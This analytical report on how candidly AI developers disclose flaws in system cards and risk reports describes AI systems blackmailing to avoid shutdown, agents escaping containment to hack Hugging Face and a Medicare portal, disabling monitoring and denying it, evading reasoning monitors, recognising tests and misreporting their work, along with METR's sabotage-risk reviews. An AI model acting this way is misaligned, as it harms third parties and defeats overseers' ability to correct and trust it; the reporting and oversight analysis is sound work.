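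Whether that supports the conclusion depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold, and the company had changed the definition earlier in the year. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz noted that the threshold had once covered models that could significantly help people make novel weapons. The new version covers only models that could functionally replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which he argued is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the card for Opus 4.8, and he thought the second label was misleading.

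A developer may have good reasons to refine a threshold as it learns more about a danger. Mowshowitz disputed the reasons in this case, because a lack of top specialists is only one of several obstacles to making such a weapon, and a model that removed the others could still be dangerous. Someone comparing cards from different months might see the same verdict of "not CB-2" and assume that the models had passed the same test, and describing the change as a "clarification" would not correct that impression.

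Anthropic's conclusion about AI research rests more heavily on judgement. It reports that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its research staff, and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz had complained about the evidence for Opus 5 in July, writing in *Claude Opus 5* that the models had reached the top of the scale on the autonomy tests, so Anthropic was relying on impressions. A test on which every recent model gets nearly full marks can no longer show that a model falls below a danger threshold. Internal measures can help fill the gap, but outsiders can't rerun them as they can a public test.

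The Opus 5.5 summary describes some specific limitations without saying how large they are. Anthropic calls the model's performance on its standard safety tests broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. In longer conversations, it reports, the model got better at handling questions about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Anthropic had switched off the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so customers should see fewer failures. Because the summary gives no figures for any of these changes, readers who stop there have to trust that "broadly comparable" is a fair description.

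The launch announcement is vaguer still. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated test of behaviour. It adds that Anthropic has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It acknowledges that the testing "still has limits", but doesn't say which behaviour it might miss.

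### Late corrections and missing reports

Developers can revise a card after publication, and both companies list their changes at the front. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of failures in them did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page dated 3 September, states that Astra is better aligned but does not mention the model's awareness of being tested. The summary in the revised card makes the same claim but directs readers to that limitation. OpenAI probably added the sentence about the limitation in the revision, after many customers had already read the original.

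Other changes corrected numbers. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a web-research test from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better method found three more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic said it marked those answers as wrong without rerunning the whole test. Publishing corrections this small does almost no harm to a developer's reputation, and it lets readers see what changed and when, which they could not do if the company replaced the file without notice.

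Reed and colleagues found that in spring 2025 some companies had released no report for their flagship models, and that others had included too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. Critics can examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning in detail because the two companies publish so much of it. A developer that publishes nothing gives critics no weak arguments to quote, so it may attract less criticism.

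## How do an AI developer's incentives differ from a scientist's?

Most scientists need to publish papers to get jobs and grants. An AI developer makes its money from the model, not from the system card released with it. Scientists and developers also face different consequences when they admit a flaw.

| | Scientist with a paper | Developer with a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | An editor, advised by reviewers | The developer |
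| Who can repeat the test | Other scientists, if they have the methods and materials | Often only the developer |
| What a bad result costs | Rejection, or a less prestigious journal | A delayed or cancelled product |
| What getting caught costs | A retraction and a damaged personal reputation | Lost trust, investigations and lawsuits, which fall mainly on the company |
| How much time there is | Usually months | Often weeks or days before a launch |
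| Who may lawfully be told | Almost anyone, apart from private or contractual information | Outsiders, within the limits of confidentiality agreements and rules on security and share sales |

A journal editor can reject a scientist's paper or insist on a more modest conclusion, while an AI developer's own executives decide whether to release a model and what to publish about it. Samadi observes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that system cards support scrutiny but stay under the control of the organisations whose systems they describe.

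Outsiders can repeat only some of a developer's tests. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that the evidence that matters most to the decision is often not public. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds that a lack of reporting standards hinders transparency. The reliability of the private evidence is also disputed. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, has published an argument that tests of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. The models probably recognise many of the tests, and they might deliberately do badly on some. Outsiders can't settle this dispute if they cannot repeat the tests.

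A developer can lose far more from a bad result than a scientist can. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Such pauses leave expensive computers idle and give rivals time to catch up. The delay here was short, as Astra went on sale less than four weeks after the warning.

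Scientists put their names on their papers, and a retraction can reduce citations to their earlier work. When a company leaves a flaw out of a system card, outsiders may never learn who made the decision. The card also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a new card in November. By the time someone exposes an omission, many customers may have moved to a newer model.

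AI developers move faster than scientists, which leaves them less time for checking before release. Medical journals often take more than six months to publish a paper, while Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. A scientist who is unsure about a result can usually run another experiment, though a rival may publish first. A developer that runs another test may miss a launch date its customers and investors expect.

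A scientist who finds a flaw can usually tell anyone about it, but a developer's employees normally owe their employer confidentiality. Early publication can also put others at risk. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI privately told the software company JFrog about a weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited in one of JFrog's products. Telling the public first would have given attackers a chance to exploit the weakness before JFrog had a fix ready. Some delay is therefore legitimate, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is delaying to protect others or itself.

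### Reasons to be candid, and reasons not to be

A business that lets an AI agent handle its files needs to know how the agent fails, and is more likely to trust a developer that has warned it of problems before. Developers also benefit from the trust of governments, which are both customers and potential regulators. Candour may also help with recruitment, since some researchers want to work for a company that takes danger seriously. This effect is hard to measure because those researchers also care about pay and interesting work.

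Another benefit of writing for critical readers is that it gives employees a reason to check their evidence. They may sincerely believe that their model is safe even when that evidence is poor. If outsiders then find a mistake, the staff learn from it too.

Safety can also be a selling point. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had released its new models with a full safety report, while critics were complaining that Google and OpenAI had published theirs late or not at all. But a company that sells itself as safe has more to lose by admitting a lapse. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Competition over safety may lead companies to reassure customers when they should warn them.

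The most obvious argument against candour is that if two models have the same flaw and only one developer reports it, customers may wrongly choose the other model. Critics, lawyers and investigators can also use a company's admissions against it. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a blog post by savvyoverthinking, built a case against Anthropic from admissions in the company's February 2026 system card, including that the model hid misbehaviour from monitoring better than its predecessors had. Another blogger, astral100, describes a double bind in which companies that disclose risks provide evidence against themselves, companies that don't are accused of hiding them, and companies that disclose selectively look worst of all when someone finds out.

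Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share offerings. News of a serious flaw could lower the price that investors are willing to pay. But an offering also makes it riskier to hide a flaw, because investors who later find out that the company hid it may sue.

Suppose, for example, that admitting a flaw would cost a developer $10 million in lost sales and legal fees. If the developer hides the flaw and outsiders find out, it loses the same $10 million plus $90 million more for the cover-up. Admitting the flaw is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

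Suppose that admitting the flaw would also delay the model and cost the developer another $500 million, for a total of $510 million. If the developer hides the flaw and the truth comes out only after the model has earned its money, the developer loses at most $100 million. Hiding the flaw is then cheaper even if discovery is certain.

On this reasoning, developers will most readily admit flaws that do not threaten a release. OpenAI's clear account of how refusals lowered Astra's biology scores fits this pattern, since the admission did the company little harm. But companies do not always calculate like this, and the people who run them may care about more than money.

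### The blackmail test

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The card was 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the attention it received went to a single test.

According to Quartz, Anthropic's staff asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails suggested that the company would soon take the model offline, and others revealed that the person responsible for this decision was having an affair. The staff then told the model to consider what to do next. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the company kept it running. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reported that it did so 84% of the time, far more often than earlier versions.

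Some coverage was careful. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the model did not begin with blackmail. Fortune called the test "fictional and highly contrived", though it concluded that the model could plan unethical actions when it had a goal like survival and no ethical options. Other outlets were more dramatic. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* wrote of a "startling ultimatum" to engineers who had tried to deactivate the model. Someone who read only the headline might have thought the model had threatened Anthropic's own engineers.

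Within a week, Anthropic was accused of exploiting people's fears. On 28 May, Bæk (2025), who has a background in public relations, suggested on a marketing company's blog that the experiment might reveal less about the model's risk than about Anthropic's ambition to shape the rules for AI. On this view, alarming results help a company that wants governments to regulate AI and ask for its advice.

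Others thought Anthropic should have been more alarmed. In the comments on *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, one reader weighed two possible responses to the model's bad behaviour. Anthropic could treat the behaviour as already dangerous and have its repairs audited before release, or it could do its best to repair the problem and publish as much as possible, so that people would understand the behaviour better before it appeared in more capable models. The reader thought the second made more sense. This is also a reply to the charge of scaremongering, because a behaviour can be worth reporting even if it poses little danger at the time.

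Bæk may be right that Anthropic benefited from the attention, but a company can have a selfish reason to publish something true. It matters more whether readers could see how little the 84% figure showed about ordinary use. Anthropic described the fictional company and the emails, which are the details a sceptic needs. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have had reason to leave them out. But many people who read the news never saw those details, and Anthropic could have predicted that a percentage attached to the word "blackmail" would reach more people than its caveats.

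The episode also shows how candour can put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic got the blackmail headlines because it ran the test and published the result. A rival whose model behaved the same way would have avoided such headlines if it hadn't run the test or published a result. Anthropic still published long cards with unflattering results in 2026, but whether the headlines discouraged other developers is unknown.

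### Who reported the incidents of 2026 first?

A developer chooses which tests to put in a system card. It has less control over what gets disclosed when its model breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim may notice. OpenAI had several such incidents in 2026, as well as some that stayed inside the company.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first |
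|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Two agents undermined internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October | Not stated | By 21 October | OpenAI |

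OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of its agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it also informed law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

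OpenAI then found stolen Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials while investigating suspicious activity on its own network. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public the following day. The ten days in the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* are counted from the start of the attack, but for most of that time OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible.

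OpenAI deserves only limited credit for its prompt admission, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and an attempt to hide the connection might well have failed. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They shut it down, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signs. It had found a serious problem and partly repaired it before the public knew about it.

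The Medicare case was slower at every stage. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. That was 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

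Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. The company accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hugging Face showed that this was possible by publishing its first notice three days after the attack on it ended, while it was still working out the effects on customers. It later added detail and corrected the reported length of the attack and its description of the data (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). An early notice can be candid if it states what the investigators don't yet know.

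The agency, like OpenAI, had a reason to keep the Medicare breach quiet. It read the email on 11 September, but news of the breach did not reach the prime minister's office until 19 September. On 18 September, a government employee asked whether OpenAI was going to report the breach publicly. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek the company's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. OpenAI therefore cannot be blamed for all of the 13 days between the email and the public announcement. A victim may also prefer silence because it is embarrassed or has not yet secured its systems.

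The delay made matters worse for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the company took "way too long" and calling the way it notified the government "unacceptable". His government set up a taskforce, and Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that officials considered referring the case to the police. Information Age adds that the incident gave ministers another reason to introduce AI safety legislation. An earlier warning would have removed one of Albanese's main complaints, though it would not have excused the breach.

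OpenAI disclosed the later incidents sooner. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training got round a block on internet access on 20 September, and that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI reported the incident five days later. In October one agent held back an internal alert about possible misbehaviour, and another removed a monitoring safeguard and then denied it. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that OpenAI identified no outside parties affected by either incident. These disclosures are better evidence of candour than the Hugging Face admission, because no victim was likely to reveal the incidents if OpenAI had kept quiet.

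OpenAI may have become more open, or its monitoring may have improved. It had also set itself deadlines by then. The Australian emails cite news reports that it would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, so it can't show how typical these delays are.

Hugging Face also gave more technical detail than OpenAI. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in a July headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published a 37-page report a month later, but Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that it was still less technical than Hugging Face's shorter one, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions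 it had given the agents. The victim of an attack can help others defend themselves by publishing such details, and has less to fear from doing so. If the company responsible publishes them, they could help someone prove it was negligent.

One company's admission may make it easier for others to make their own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Neither company had to be the first to admit this. But they may also have started looking for such incidents only after they heard about OpenAI's.

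### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. It confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short in staying within its authorised limits and in telling users what it had done.

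GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI found it hard to balance persistence with safety. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there to stop it. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work.

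The decision is evidence against the idea that a developer will always put a release first. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when it would have wanted good news. However, the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and customers still had a powerful model to use. After the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, another agent that exceeded its limits could have been very expensive. Customers would also have noticed for themselves if the model misreported its work.

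OpenAI acted on the flaw and disclosed it, but gave little detail. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify the evaluations. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so the public may learn less about a model that failed its tests than about one that passed. Science has a similar problem when null results go unpublished.

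In its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems related to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be much milder. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the fault or accepted a lower standard.

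### Will system cards get worse?

System cards may become less candid as AI becomes more powerful, mainly because developers will be more tempted to mislead. A developer can truthfully call the risk low when its model poses very little danger, but if later models are much more dangerous, it has to distort the evidence more to keep saying so.

The consequences of honesty would also grow. A government that learned of a serious danger might order a company to stop, and a foreign government might see the technology as a military threat. The public might protest, and the company's own employees might refuse to continue. If the company also believed it was close to winning or losing a race with its rivals, even a short delay would seem very damaging. It would then have reasons to withhold what it knew from all these groups.

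Checking the cards could become harder at the same time. If AI speeds up research, outsiders will have less time to study a card before it is out of date or the danger has arrived. Developers will have more secrets and guard them more closely, so their arguments will depend more on evidence outsiders cannot see. Under time pressure, they may test early versions of a model instead of the one they release.

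Developers may also leave more of the writing to AI. This does little harm while AI writes cards so obviously bad that people won't rely on it, or once it writes good ones. It would do the most harm in between, when the cards are just good enough for busy staff to accept.

Other changes could make the cards better. AI could repeat experiments many more times and read far more records of what a model did. As more comes to depend on the cards, developers might put more effort into them, and governments, rivals and the public would have more reason to examine them. But a company can use the extra effort to make a card more persuasive as well as more accurate. Closer examination is more promising, because it makes someone more likely to discover an omission. Nobody has measured these opposing effects, so the prediction that cards will get worse is a judgement about which will be stronger. The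 same reasoning applies to the risk reports that developers write about themselves, but less to reports by outside bodies such as METR, which do not have a model to sell.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reported several ways the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that users could get round the model's safeguards more easily, and had to adjust what it would refuse. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the results worrying but praised the company for reporting some of them plainly. This reporting is evidence against a simple decline in candour. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so the card does not show what a developer would write if an honest report would prevent the release.

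Outsiders could respond to the expected decline by reviewing every important card in detail. They could check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence and whether something else could explain the results, such as a model recognising a test. They could also ask each test's designers how they interpret the scores. If a developer relies on private evidence, the reviewers could press it to show that evidence to someone they trust.

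Such reviews could backfire if they punished a poor card more than a missing one. Suppose a company loses five points of reputation for each flaw it admits and three points for publishing no card. A company with two flaws to admit would lose ten points by publishing, so it does better publishing nothing. Unravelling would prevent this if readers assumed the worst about a missing card, but critics have nothing to quote when there is no card. For this company to do better by publishing, the penalty for having no card would have to be more than ten points.

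*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, another LessWrong post, argues that the stakes are too high and the incentives too bad for leniency towards developers' reports. This is compatible with the view that critics should hold back if they are harsh about a weak argument and even harsher about a missing card. For example, a reviewer who criticises one company for a training mistake it admitted could also point out that a rival has not said whether it made the same mistake, and ask the rival to answer.

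That works when the reviewer knows what to ask. Anyone can see when a company releases a model without a model card, but no outsider knew to ask about the Medicare breach, which went unreported for months.

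## Has outside scrutiny made AI developers more open about flaws?

A reviewer who sees a developer's unpublished evidence can ask about problems that other critics don't know about. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let the nonprofit METR read unredacted versions of its risk reports, question the company about them and publish its opinion of their reasoning. METR also lists the objections it dropped when Anthropic revised a report, so outsiders can see some of the changes that followed from its review.

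METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion. A significant issue makes part of the argument less certain without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue would lead METR to disagree with the conclusion. In three of its reviews, METR compared an earlier and a later version and found no critical issues.

| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Significant issues | Minor issues |
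|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Down from 6 to 3 | Down from 17 to 9 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 2 removed | 6 removed |
| Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | April 2026 | 1 removed | 1 removed |

The pilot figures understate the changes, because METR added some new issues while Anthropic was dealing with old ones. In the April review, METR removed the two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but Anthropic had not yet done so.

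### A question about training

Anthropic released a pilot report on sabotage risk in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with a review by its own staff and another by METR. The company argued that the risk of Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of Anthropic's control, was very low but not negligible. It described the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its scaling policy.

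For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, including that Anthropic had not directly trained the model's chain of thought to look acceptable.

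That assumption matters because Anthropic looks for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Its reasoning would then look innocent whether or not it was cheating.

Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later described, in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had handled the problem in several models.

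This is the clearest case of outside scrutiny making a developer more open, because METR recorded the order of events. Anthropic's staff seem not to have looked closely enough at the problem until someone asked, though METR doesn't suggest they had been hiding it. A reader of the finished report could not have known to ask about it.

METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

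METR and Anthropic still disagreed on some points. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might recognise a test so easily that it would not need to write anything down, so a model that behaved well in Anthropic's tests might have known that they were tests. This made METR slightly less confident, but it still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage.

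METR accepted the redactions but suggested that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden information about how far its models had advanced between generations. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, so readers learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on. Anthropic did not publish the estimate itself, and METR agreed with that decision.

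### What Anthropic changed in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR its report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the internal review, and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft of its criticisms on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that the revision resolved. Anthropic had argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for its results. METR pointed out that such goals might also arise in other stages of training. It also wanted Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

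Another change concerned an unreported result. Anthropic had written that it had no confidence in one test because it hadn't managed to bring out the model's full ability, but didn't give the score. It told METR privately that the score was low and then added information to the report, and METR dropped its objection.

METR still had its main objections after the revision. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. In its own tests, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought the assessment might also have missed other misbehaviour, some of it more severe.

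The review also made public some weaknesses that Anthropic had mentioned only in correspondence. The company had scanned its training environments for any that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported.

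Anthropic had little to lose by admitting the second problem, since the mistake had made its model look more dangerous. But the problem made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

None of this changed the conclusion. METR agreed with the February version that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and repeated that judgement word for word for the March version. It recommends that people read its review of the February version, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it and so preserves a record of what Anthropic argued before any outside criticism.

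### The missing survey answer

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on an employee survey to show that the model could not automate AI research. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

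According to the system card, three people initially said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its March review, METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured them, but accepted that all five had changed their answers.

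METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic supplied the survey questions and details of the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a negative.

In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. An accurate account would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not answer directly. METR had read the full text of the sabotage report and still repeated Anthropic's mistake, because it could not have found the mistake without information about the survey itself. Anthropic deserves some credit for supplying the fact that contradicted its own claim.

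One missing answer out of 16 hardly changes the result, and METR was more worried about the survey's design. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance", which covers both 1% and 45%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, so that result can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

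The survey's wording may also have swayed employees' answers. They could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a level requiring stricter safeguards. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

The follow-up could also have biased the results even if nobody felt pressured. Suppose two employees misread the question, so that one answered too high and the other too low. By contacting only people who gave high answers, Anthropic would correct the first mistake but not the second. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and found no sign in them that Anthropic had pushed hard for a particular answer.

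METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out complete automation of research, because AI could be dangerous without it. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, yet agrees that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 reassured it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

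METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it, relying instead on evidence from months of public use. These positions are consistent, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have such evidence. METR wrote that, without outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections critical.

METR expected Anthropic to state that one person had not answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections are useful, but they could not fix a survey Anthropic had already run. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking indicators that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research.

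### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

By August 2026, Anthropic was discussing the speed of research as well as whether AI could take it over. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its policy changes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

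A threshold based on speed partly addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate dramatically before AI fully automated it. Anthropic may have made the change for other reasons, and METR's published account does not show that METR's review caused it.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It read a private version of the report and saw extensive internal data, which it was also using for a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

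The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how close the company's speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up in the public version, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

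Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but someone who read only that statement would have assumed there was a margin, when the company itself thought there might be none. Such estimates are very imprecise. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess for October was also about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. When the uncertainty is this large, saying that the central estimate falls slightly below the line tells readers almost nothing and could easily mislead them.

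Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further than the review. She thinks, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The question affects more than the preparations Anthropic promised. As long as Anthropic decides that its models are below the line, its commitment to outside review of heavily redacted reports does not apply, and any review remains voluntary.

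Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the report relied on most heavily, and McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the evidence could show others how to go faster. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he did not address whether the July models had crossed the threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy.

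### Were the reviews responsible?

METR also reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger of models pursuing their own goals in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this as a relatively lightweight review based only on the internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

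That section of Anthropic's report lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. METR had raised both concerns in its reviews of the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic may have included them because METR kept raising them, but by then Anthropic's own staff and other testers had plenty of reasons to worry about them too.

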